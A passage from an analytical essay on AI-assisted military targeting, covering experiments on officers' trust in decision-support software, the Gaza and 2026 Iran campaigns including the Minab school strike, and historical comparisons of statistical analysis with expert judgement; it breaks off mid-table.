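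The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to military training. The civilians came from nine countries, and the researchers surveyed them in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But the experiment depends on people's expectations of AI, which may have changed a lot in those years. The civilians were also right in only 52 per cent of practice rounds, barely better than chance, so any who knew they were guessing had good reason to listen to an adviser.

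### Decisions about whether to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. This difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

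The researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion, but a participant who hesitates to kill people on a machine's advice has not necessarily made a mistake. To show a mistake, they would need cases in which the software was right and the refusal was wrong. The abstract says that extra detail led to more thoughtful evaluations, but it might also have reassured some people without improving their decisions.

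Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about deference. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have sometimes left such targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Shereshevsky argues on theoretical grounds that software could remove that limit even if officers examined every recommendation carefully.

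In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment with 81 officer cadets in Australia. The cadets watched short films through the sights of a simulated remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, some correct and some incorrect. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly.

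In one set of films, the cadets did worse when the person carried a camera rather than a rifle. A correct label could have helped them with the camera, but they seem to have relied on what they saw. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels might be wrong, which may have encouraged them to ignore every label. The study had only 81 participants, so the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

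Participants in both the Australian films and the easier aircraft rounds could check the software's answer by looking. An officer whose software gives a building a 90 per cent chance of containing launchers usually cannot look inside. People may defer more when they cannot check the answer independently, but neither experiment tests this well.

### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from the group that supplies future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko used a conjoint design, varying nine features at random to estimate how much each one affected trust. They included the technology's precision, how independently it operated and how many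 civilians died.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the effects were:

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy, instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
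| Collecting intelligence, instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |

The officers' trust in AI depended on how it was used. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on that trust. It made little difference whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology, so a supposed arms race did not make them more trusting.

Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. This casts some doubt on the idea that young officers are naturally careful with AI, although stating trust in an imaginary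 weapon is very different from deciding whether to change an answer.

Lushenko's survey described Army forces adopting "a new AI-enabled military technology" on the ground, in the air or in space. None of the officers had to accept or reject advice about whether to start, continue or end a war. Lushenko presents their ratings as evidence about strategic-level decisions, but in 2024 described the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield.

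### Why plans are harder to test

An experimenter can know in advance whether an aircraft is friendly, but nobody can know in advance whether a campaign plan will work. In the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) points out that even a successful plan may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff also warns that trusting a recommendation because it matches an officer's experience can reinforce the officer's biases.

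Pfaff bases this argument on Army doctrine, cognitive science and the philosophy of knowledge, not on an experiment. In one imagined case, software flags enemy armoured vehicles that are spread too widely for a normal defence and spaced too irregularly for an attack. Soldiers consider whether the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, then look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other.

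Pfaff wants the Army to judge people, data and software as a single system, by how well it fits its surroundings. Evaluators would ask whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps staff form plausible explanations and improves decisions as feedback arrives. But Pfaff's argument cannot show how often officers accept a bad plan. Forecasts are easier to study than plans because researchers can compare large numbers of them with what happened, as they have done with expert forecasters.

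### Careers, deadlines and superiors

The West Point cadets had little to lose by giving a wrong answer, because they earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. They had only seconds to answer, but they faced no growing backlog and no senior officer was pressing them to go faster. According to an article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, people in very fast targeting systems will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI or change settings without permission. The experiments did not create the workload needed to test that prediction.

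They also cannot distinguish between believing a recommendation and approving it. An officer with automation bias believes the software, while one responding to institutional incentives may think it is wrong and approve the strike anyway, because refusing would mean explaining the delay to a superior who wants more targets. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation could, through its procedures, tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from senior leaders' decisions, even if no user had automation bias.

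The West Point rate of about 8 per cent may therefore serve as a baseline for testing the institutional explanation. If officers doing a similar task followed wrong advice much more often when their careers depended on speed, the increase would be hard to explain by individual psychology alone.

A direct test would put staff officers through the same exercise but randomly assign how they were rated. Evaluators would rate one group on how many recommendations it processed and another on the quality of its reasoning. The multitask model implies that this difference should matter. Some of the recommendations would be wrong. Researchers would ask each officer privately how likely each recommendation was to be right, then compare the answer with what the officer approved in front of a superior. If the officers rated on volume had the same private doubts as the others but approved more of the wrong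 recommendations, the incentive would be the likely cause.

Such a test need not be very large. The researchers would need about 250 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 8 to 16 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Fifty officers per group could supply these by judging five recommendations each, but the researchers would need somewhat more decisions because those by the same officer tend to be alike.

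The exercise would also need a strategic question. Researchers could show teams a dashboard on which the counts of targets struck and enemy losses rise every week, alongside reports that the enemy government is no closer to negotiating. They could then ask the teams whether the campaign should continue, and see whether teams whose superiors had praised the dashboard gave it more weight.

No one appears to have published an experiment like this. In May 2026 Kahn and colleagues were still suggesting team-based laboratory experiments on organisational orders as future research. The Pentagon's records might partly substitute for such an experiment. Investigators could compare how often staffs accepted wrong recommendations before and after January 2026, when Hegseth ordered that AI funding be tied to usage. But the war with Iran began within weeks of his order, so they would have to separate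 the order's effect from that of a much heavier workload.

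## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show?

The wars in Gaza and Iran are a less controlled test of the role of institutional incentives than an experiment would be. In October 2023 Hamas surprised Israel across one of the most closely watched borders in the world, and Israel then bombed Gaza with the help of software that suggested targets. In 2026 the United States used Maven to strike thousands of targets in Iran, and American missiles hit a primary school on the first day. Political pressure, career incentives and procurement could explain much of what went wrong, but so could other causes. Orders, budgets and testimony about what superiors rewarded are therefore better evidence of the role of incentives than failures that are merely consistent with it.

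### The surprise of 7 October 2023

Thousands of gunmen led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, broke into southern Israel on 7 October 2023. They killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Less than two years earlier, Israel had finished a border barrier costing about $1.1 billion, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled guns. Benny Gantz, then defence minister, had said it put a wall of iron, sensors and concrete between Hamas and the people of the south. Hamas bombed the guns and communications towers with small drones, and many of the soldiers watching the screens lost their camera feeds.

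The Israeli army published summaries of its inquiries in February 2025. According to the Associated Press, the army had expected Hamas to invade from eight points at most, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Commanders believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war, and they kept few troops at the border, relying on intelligence and the barrier to protect it. Hours before the attack, Hamas fighters switched their phones to the Israeli network. Officers noticed this and other signs but did not expect an imminent invasion.

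Israel had also let some of its other intelligence skills decline. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, had stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. The Washington Post later reported that engineers and technologists made up about 60 per cent of the unit by then, twice their share a decade earlier. Former officers told the newspaper that the unit's culture of raising warnings had weakened. In July 2025 The Jerusalem Post reported that military intelligence would train all its staff in Islamic studies and half of them in Arabic. It would also reopen a department for promoting Arabic in schools that the army had closed to save money.

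These cuts do not explain the most important missed warning. More than a year before the attack, the army had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages, which it called "Jericho Walls". The plan described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out cameras and guns, and fighters crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division guarding Gaza praised the analysis but called the scenario imaginary, according to The New York Times. The army already had a translated plan and an analyst who understood it, so more Arabic expertise or fewer engineers would not have been enough.

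A fixed belief about Hamas explains the colonel's reply better. Many Israeli officials thought that Hamas preferred to govern Gaza and could be kept quiet with money and work permits. Israel had made a similar mistake without algorithms in 1973, when its intelligence chiefs were convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft. In November 2025, a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that the army had failed to give a warning despite having excellent intelligence.

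The barrier made the mistaken belief more dangerous. If commanders had doubted the sensors, they might have kept more soldiers on the border even if they thought an invasion was unlikely. Gantz's speech shows that politicians valued the barrier as a visible achievement, and the closure of the Arabic department shows that a budget cut reduced expertise. But there is no public evidence that the money saved went to sensors, or that officers ignored the Hamas plan for the sake of their careers, so both links are inferences.

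### The Gospel and Lavender

In earlier wars Israel had sometimes run short of targets in Gaza. In 2019 the army set up a targets directorate to find more. The directorate's software included the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. According to army figures reported by The Guardian, Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days after 7 October, or about 430 a day. During the 51-day war of 2014 it had struck about 100 a day.

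The best evidence that numbers affected how officers worked comes from the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. In November 2023 they quoted a former member of the targets directorate, who compared the directorate to a factory. The source said staff had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged by how many they produced. This is almost exactly the incentive in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. But this is one anonymous person's account, and the magazines published no evaluation form or promotion record to support it.

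In April 2024 the magazines reported on Lavender, which they said scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six intelligence officers told them that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Commanders approved its wide use after a sample check suggested that about 10 per cent of the results were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If the error rate held across all of them, about 3,700 were not militants.

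The army denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The two magazines are strongly critical of the Israeli government, but their sources gave specific, broadly consistent accounts. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name would help settle the dispute, but the army has not published them.

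One of the officers said superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets. If that is accurate, the pressure could explain why staff approved names so quickly. Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment were reluctant to approve strikes on a machine's advice, but they had no superior demanding more targets. The shouting could also have had nothing to do with careers, since Israel had just suffered the deadliest attack in its history and commanders wanted to hit Hamas quickly.

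The number of targets could not show whether the war would end Hamas's rule. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited a different figure as a sign of progress, saying in February 2024 that Israeli forces had broken up 18 of Hamas's 24 battalions. Hamas kept fighting in smaller groups, and when a ceasefire began in October 2025 it still controlled the part of Gaza that Israeli troops had left. Not everyone in the army equated such figures with victory. In June 2024 its chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said publicly that Hamas was an idea and that promising to make it disappear misled the public. Netanyahu clearly used numbers to show progress, but the claim that his need for them drove the army to produce more targets is an inference.

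### Counting targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and an air strike that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said the American operation, Epic Fury, had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours". Officials kept publishing totals. On 8 April the White House reported more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

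| End of period | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | About 410 |
| 6 April (day 38) | More than 13,000 | About 290 |

The pace fell by about 70 per cent while the total kept growing. A running total can never go down, so it seems to show progress for as long as a campaign continues. Commanders need the figures to plan flights and replace missiles. But when a president's staff publish them as a summary of the war, they invite the public to mistake the amount of military activity for what it has achieved.

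Air Force doctrine recommends that planners start with an objective, decide what effect would achieve it, and only then choose targets and weapons. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* applies this doctrine to the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that Iran closed during the war. American aircraft could destroy boats, launchers and drone sites there, but Iran needed only a credible threat to keep ships away. Halving Iran's launchers would raise the total of targets destroyed but might not persuade any tanker captains to sail.

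### Did the campaign meet its aims?

The White House eventually settled on four aims: destroying Iran's ballistic missiles, destroying its navy, cutting off its support for allied armed groups, and ensuring that it never acquired a nuclear weapon. The administration has a reasonable case on the first two. Even *Strategic Attack on Iran* says that the United States gained complete control of the air very quickly and hit Iran almost at will. American casualties were few. If the purpose was to leave Iran with fewer missiles and ships, the number destroyed is close to a direct measure of success, provided Iran cannot soon replace them. On this view, critics are judging the war by whether it brought a change of government, which Vice President JD Vance called incidental within days of the first strikes.

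Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* argues that the war was a limited military success and a strategic failure. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and hard-liners kept control. International inspectors could not establish where Iran's enriched uranium was. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in mid-June, but about three weeks later Iran began attacking merchant ships, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over. By then the United States was fighting to reopen a strait that had been open before the war, and American munitions were running low.

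Both Just Security articles give one expert's opinion, formed during the fighting. They also cannot show how dangerous Iran would have become without the war. But the evidence about the strait is hard to dismiss, because the administration itself made reopening it an aim. The changing list of aims also made failure harder to recognise. Officials asked about the government in Tehran or the strait could talk about ships or missiles instead, and cite the target total in support of either answer.

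Leaders often change their aims when a war goes badly, so replacing one aim with another does not prove that data had taken over from judgement. Killing Khamenei was a gamble on how Iranians would react, and no available figure could have settled that question. *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* blames a chain of hopeful assumptions, including that Iran would leave the strait open. A president who holds those assumptions can make the mistake without relying on data.

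### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off and given separate entrances, and the watchtowers were removed, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The school later had a painted sports ground, brightly coloured walls and a website. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

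On the morning of 28 February, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began telephoning parents to collect their children. Many pupils were still waiting when missiles hit the compound. Accounts differ on how many struck the school itself. Video and fragments suggested that the missiles were Tomahawks, which the United States was using and Iran does not have. The Associated Press found that at least five buildings in the compound had been hit (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

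The death toll is still uncertain, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept out most foreign reporters.

| Who counted | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iranian state media, as AP reported | 168 | No breakdown |
| Airwars, a British research group | 157 to 168 | 157 identified, including 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents and 3 others |

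Other early reports gave at least 165 or at least 175. Someone may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children, which would explain the highest figure. Airwars identified the victims by name, so its minimum is the most reliable independent number. It is also very close to the Iranian prosecutor's count, which includes an unborn child.

American intelligence could have corrected its records years earlier. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval building seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database officers use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

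The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The Pentagon had been trying to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but the change was years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. In 2020, GAO had warned about long-standing problems. Maven can show a commander a target in seconds, but for a fixed site it may rely on a record that nobody has corrected for a decade.

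A more troubling CNN report in July cited three sources who said the target-development software had warned senior officers that the intelligence was years old and needed checking again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Common Dreams relay the account. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. If the sources are right, the officers could have acted on the warning without knowing about the 2019 note.

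AI's contribution is less clear. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and gave their coordinates while officers planned the war. But a former senior official told the newspaper that the United States had been compiling target lists for Iran for decades, and that it would have been surprising if the building was not already on one. *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that Maven may have made an old error look more reliable by presenting it as fresh analysis. That is plausible, but there is no public record of what the officers saw on their screens.

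### An inquiry without a published report

Within about two weeks, reporters learned that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which had run the strikes, ordered a formal investigation, and the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside the command. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them for further review. An American official said the review was necessary because the failures involved several organisations and went back years.

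Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the third and broadest stage of damage assessment for Minab. One source said that leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim about Iran's nuclear sites and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The American official said instead that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The first source replied that the military could have done both at once.

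Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June both that mistakes happen in war and that he did not think the United States was responsible. Twenty-five senators demanded the full report within a week in a letter that the U.S. Senate (2026) published on 13 July. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

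In the latest account, from October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Minab school report until at least 3 November, the date of the congressional elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The report had been almost finished for months, and it blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility for the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

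### Human error, bad data or haste

Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts missed changes visible in satellite pictures, and that AI would probably not have made the same mistake. A simple internet search could have found the school. Rebecca Crootof (2026), a law professor, also holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, and recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

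People made mistakes, but "human error" does not explain why several reviews over several years reached the same wrong answer. It is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of the unpublished report. Perhaps the investigators meant that officers assumed Maven had already checked its sources. If so, AI did not misidentify the school, but their trust in the software still helped the mistake go uncorrected.

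Better data systems could have prevented the strike at several points. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the official database with public maps and flag any target that now appears as a school. Such a simple check might well have saved the children in Minab, which is a strong argument for more technology. But *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI can amplify failures already present in the targeting process. Both can be true, depending on whether an armed force uses the software to check its target list or to get through it faster.

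CNN's report suggests that better software alone might not have been enough. The existing software apparently warned that the data was old, and commanders bypassed the warning. A second warning about a school would have been harder to ignore, but people in a hurry could have bypassed that too.

Planners probably had enough time to check old targets against recent pictures, though time was short. If each check took an analyst four hours, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could check 1,000 targets in eight days. The administration had spent weeks planning the attack, although planners were also adding hundreds of new locations in the last few weeks. They could have started with the oldest files and postponed strikes on any buildings they did not reach, since buildings, unlike missile launchers, would still be there the following week.

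Commanders had a military reason to strike so many targets at once. Air Force doctrine holds that hitting many parts of an enemy's system together can paralyse it, and American aircraft struck more than 150 targets in Iraq on the first day of the 1991 war. Officers might therefore have wanted a long target list even if nobody had planned to announce its length. The doctrine better explains strikes on radars and headquarters than strikes on every building on a provincial naval base. Investigators could learn more by finding out whether anyone set a number of targets for the first day, and whether staff kept doubtful ones on the list to reach it.

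If CNN's sources are accurate, the error came from an old database, and haste best explains why it wasn't caught at the last opportunity. The evidence that political incentives caused the haste is weaker. An American official told Cohen that Hegseth and Admiral Cooper were under intense White House pressure to prove that the war had gone well, and that both had resisted sharing information. This is direct testimony about a political incentive, but it concerns how they handled information during and after the campaign, and no one has reported that the White House asked for 1,000 targets.

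Kruse's dismissal is the clearest case of a career incentive. Whatever Hegseth's motive, the dismissal gave other officers a reason to avoid unwelcome assessments. No public account shows that the people who built the target list were evaluated on how many targets they produced, so for them the career incentive is an inference from the Israeli testimony and the multitask model.

The war in Iran gives some support to the view that the procurement system favours products with a visible result. The Pentagon bought Maven quickly but left the database it relied on out of date. The Pentagon also lacked targeting staff. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could hardly find anyone to do it. Nobody has shown that money for Maven came at the expense of either the database or the targeting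 staff.

The Pentagon lost another group of experts to a political decision that had little to do with procurement. Hegseth sharply cut its civilian-protection office, ending the office's work on updating the list of schools, hospitals and other places that American forces should not attack. A former official there said the list was already out of date. The civilian-protection programme already had staff, money and the support of the officers who used it. All the top commanders Hegseth consulted in 2025 wanted to keep it intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) connects the cuts to his emphasis on "lethality".

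## When are numbers better than the judgement they replace?

Numbers look bad in most of the wars described so far, partly because critics of data-driven war tend to write about its failures. But judgement fails too. The Israeli colonel who called the warning about Hamas's plan imaginary was relying on judgement, as were the American leaders who assumed that Iran would leave the Strait of Hormuz open. On some military questions, fairly simple arithmetic has given better answers than the most experienced people available.

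### Blackett and the size of convoys

During the Second World War, merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, with warships around the edge to keep out German submarines. The Admiralty, which ran Britain's navy, believed that large convoys were more dangerous, so it preferred about 40 ships and did not allow more than 60.

The physicist Patrick Blackett directed the Admiralty's operational research, the scientific study of how forces fight. After heavy losses in the autumn of 1942, his group used two years of records to compare convoys of fewer than 40 ships with larger ones. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history site that quotes Blackett's account, the smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them, while the larger ones averaged 54 and lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so a large convoy lost no more ships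 than a small one and each ship in it was safer.

Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, so his group spent several weeks looking for an explanation, partly in the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They found that U-boats were about equally likely to sight a large convoy or a small one. A U-boat that got inside a convoy sank the same number of ships whether it was large or small, because there were always more targets than the U-boat could attack. Its chance of getting inside depended on how many escorts guarded each mile of the convoy's edge.

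Large convoys have an advantage there because merchant ships fill an area while escorts guard its perimeter. If a convoy keeps the same shape and spacing, its area grows in proportion to the number of ships, N, but its perimeter grows only with √N. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) work through the case of a convoy four times as large. In the example below, 60 merchant ships and 16 escorts sail either as four convoys or as one.

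| | Four convoys of 15 ships | One convoy of 60 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter of each convoy | 8 miles | 16 miles |
| Escorts with each convoy | 4 | 16 |
| Distance between escorts | 2 miles | 1 mile |
| Convoys for U-boats to find | 4 | 1 |

A U-boat is half as likely to get through the large convoy's screen as a small one's, and the Germans have one convoy to find instead of four. If a single U-boat attacks each convoy they find, total losses should fall to about an eighth. The actual reduction was smaller, partly because a U-boat that found a convoy called in others.

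The Admiralty changed its orders in the spring of 1943, after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to 100 ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. McCue's review of the history *Blackett's War* recounts that Blackett had first asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to sail in. He had come across the question of convoy size, which nobody had asked him to study, while assessing how well escorts protected convoys.

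American analysts found much the same pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report, gives the averages.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Escorts | Ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in the largest convoys ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest, even though the large convoys had hardly any extra escorts. The analysts warned that the losses were too few to be statistically conclusive. Still, two navies' records and a plausible mechanism all suggested that larger convoys were safer.

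The American analysts also worked out when convoys were a bad idea. Ships in US coastal convoys carried only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried alone, because they waited in port and then sailed slowly. The analysts assumed that 4 per cent of ships at sea would be lost each month in convoy and 20 per cent outside it. At those rates, convoyed ships would need six or seven months to deliver more cargo in total than ships sailing alone. If the war was going to end sooner, ships should sail alone, but nobody could work out from the records of sinkings how long the war would last.

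Another of Blackett's colleagues, the physicist E. J. Williams, improved air attacks on U-boats by ignoring the average case. Aircrews had set their depth charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down because a typical U-boat had been diving for 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived. But by then it could have turned in any direction, so the crews usually missed. Williams recommended shallower settings to catch U-boats that had been slow to dive, and the success rate rose sharply.

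Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed the scientists' advice on hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, wrote that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue thinks events there proved the scientists more right than wrong. But Blackett's figures could not settle the larger question of whether Britain's heavy bombers should attack Germany or protect shipping, because that choice involved rivalry between the services, relations with the United States and the morality of bombing.

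### Experts and simple formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies to compare expert predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The studies were mostly of clinical psychologists, who had predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Gary Klein describe this research in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

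*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a larger review, covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63, experts in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. That advantage is modest, but a formula usually costs much less than an expert, so it can be the better choice even when the two are equally accurate.

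Much of the difference arises because a person may judge the same evidence differently on different days, while a formula always treats it the same way. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas to imitate 29 clinicians who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each formula gave every test score the weight that the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

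As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through interviews and field tests, and felt sure he could tell who would do well in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested judgements closer to strategic ones by comparing experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events with what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that his highly educated experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. This weakens the case for a government relying on regional specialists instead of software. But Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, because they think large historical developments are too complex to forecast far ahead. If they are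 right, a formula would not do much better.

The studies in Grove's review concerned patients, students and employees, who come in large numbers and rarely try to defeat the person making the prediction. These studies are good evidence about choosing officers or predicting who will leave the army, but much weaker evidence about wars.

### Does "military judgement" hide service interests?

Alain Enthoven and his deputy K. Wayne Smith made a harsher charge than inconsistency in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), their book about the Pentagon under McNamara. They argued that an appeal to military judgement often protected the interests of the service making it. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of Defense Analysis* recalls their complaint that leaving decisions to such judgement also weakened civilian control. Time's review of the book, *Too Little McNamara?*, summed up the service leaders' basic idea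 as "more of everything".

The pattern of disagreement between the services over nuclear weapons supports the charge. The Navy calculated how many missile submarines the country needed without mentioning the Air Force's bombers, while the Air Force campaigned for a new bomber. If officers were simply applying their experience, their views should not have depended so much on which service they belonged to. None of this required dishonesty, because an officer could sincerely believe in the weapon he had flown or commanded for twenty years. But a secretary who asked only the Air Force about bombers was likely to hear that he needed more of them.

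The civilians who demanded calculations from admirals made one of their own best-known decisions without any. Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022) quotes Enthoven's testimony about the TFX, an aircraft that McNamara wanted the Navy and the Air Force to share. Enthoven said the decision rested on "the common sense judgment" that the two services' needs were similar enough. He could point to the F-4, a fighter that both services did use. But the TFX had been a showpiece for the new methods, and the Navy abandoned its version in 1968.

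Officers also accused the analysts of wanting power. A reply to Enthoven in American Heritage's *Military vs Civilian* argued that McNamara's civilians had taken over the work of generals and admirals, and disputed how well they had done it. The quarrel continued after McNamara. Hodgson uses interviews and archives in a monograph that follows arguments over analysis and military judgement through decades of debate about nuclear-powered surface ships.

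Enthoven and Smith's argument therefore supports independent analysis more than numbers themselves. The US military command in Vietnam (MACV) also had interests to protect, and it used figures to do so. An outsider would have needed separate data to challenge its count of the enemy, just as an outsider needed separate calculations to challenge the Air Force.

### When to trust an expert and when to trust a formula

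Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expertise but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad intuition. Klein had studied people with very good intuition, including fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would unfold, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Other researchers studied intensive-care nurses who could spot an infection in a newborn before blood tests showed it.

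They concluded that people develop reliable intuition only when the environment is regular enough to contain useful clues and people can learn those clues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander, for example, sees many fires and soon finds out whether the roof held. Experts can feel just as confident without those conditions, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

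A formula tends to outperform people when the clues are weak, because it can detect patterns too faint for people to notice and apply them consistently. It also tends to do better when the task is highly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Building one requires the right variables, a result that can be measured reliably, many similar cases and conditions that will not change much. The formula must also be worth the cost.

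These conditions give very different answers for four military tasks.

| Task | Similar past cases | Feedback | Enemy's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
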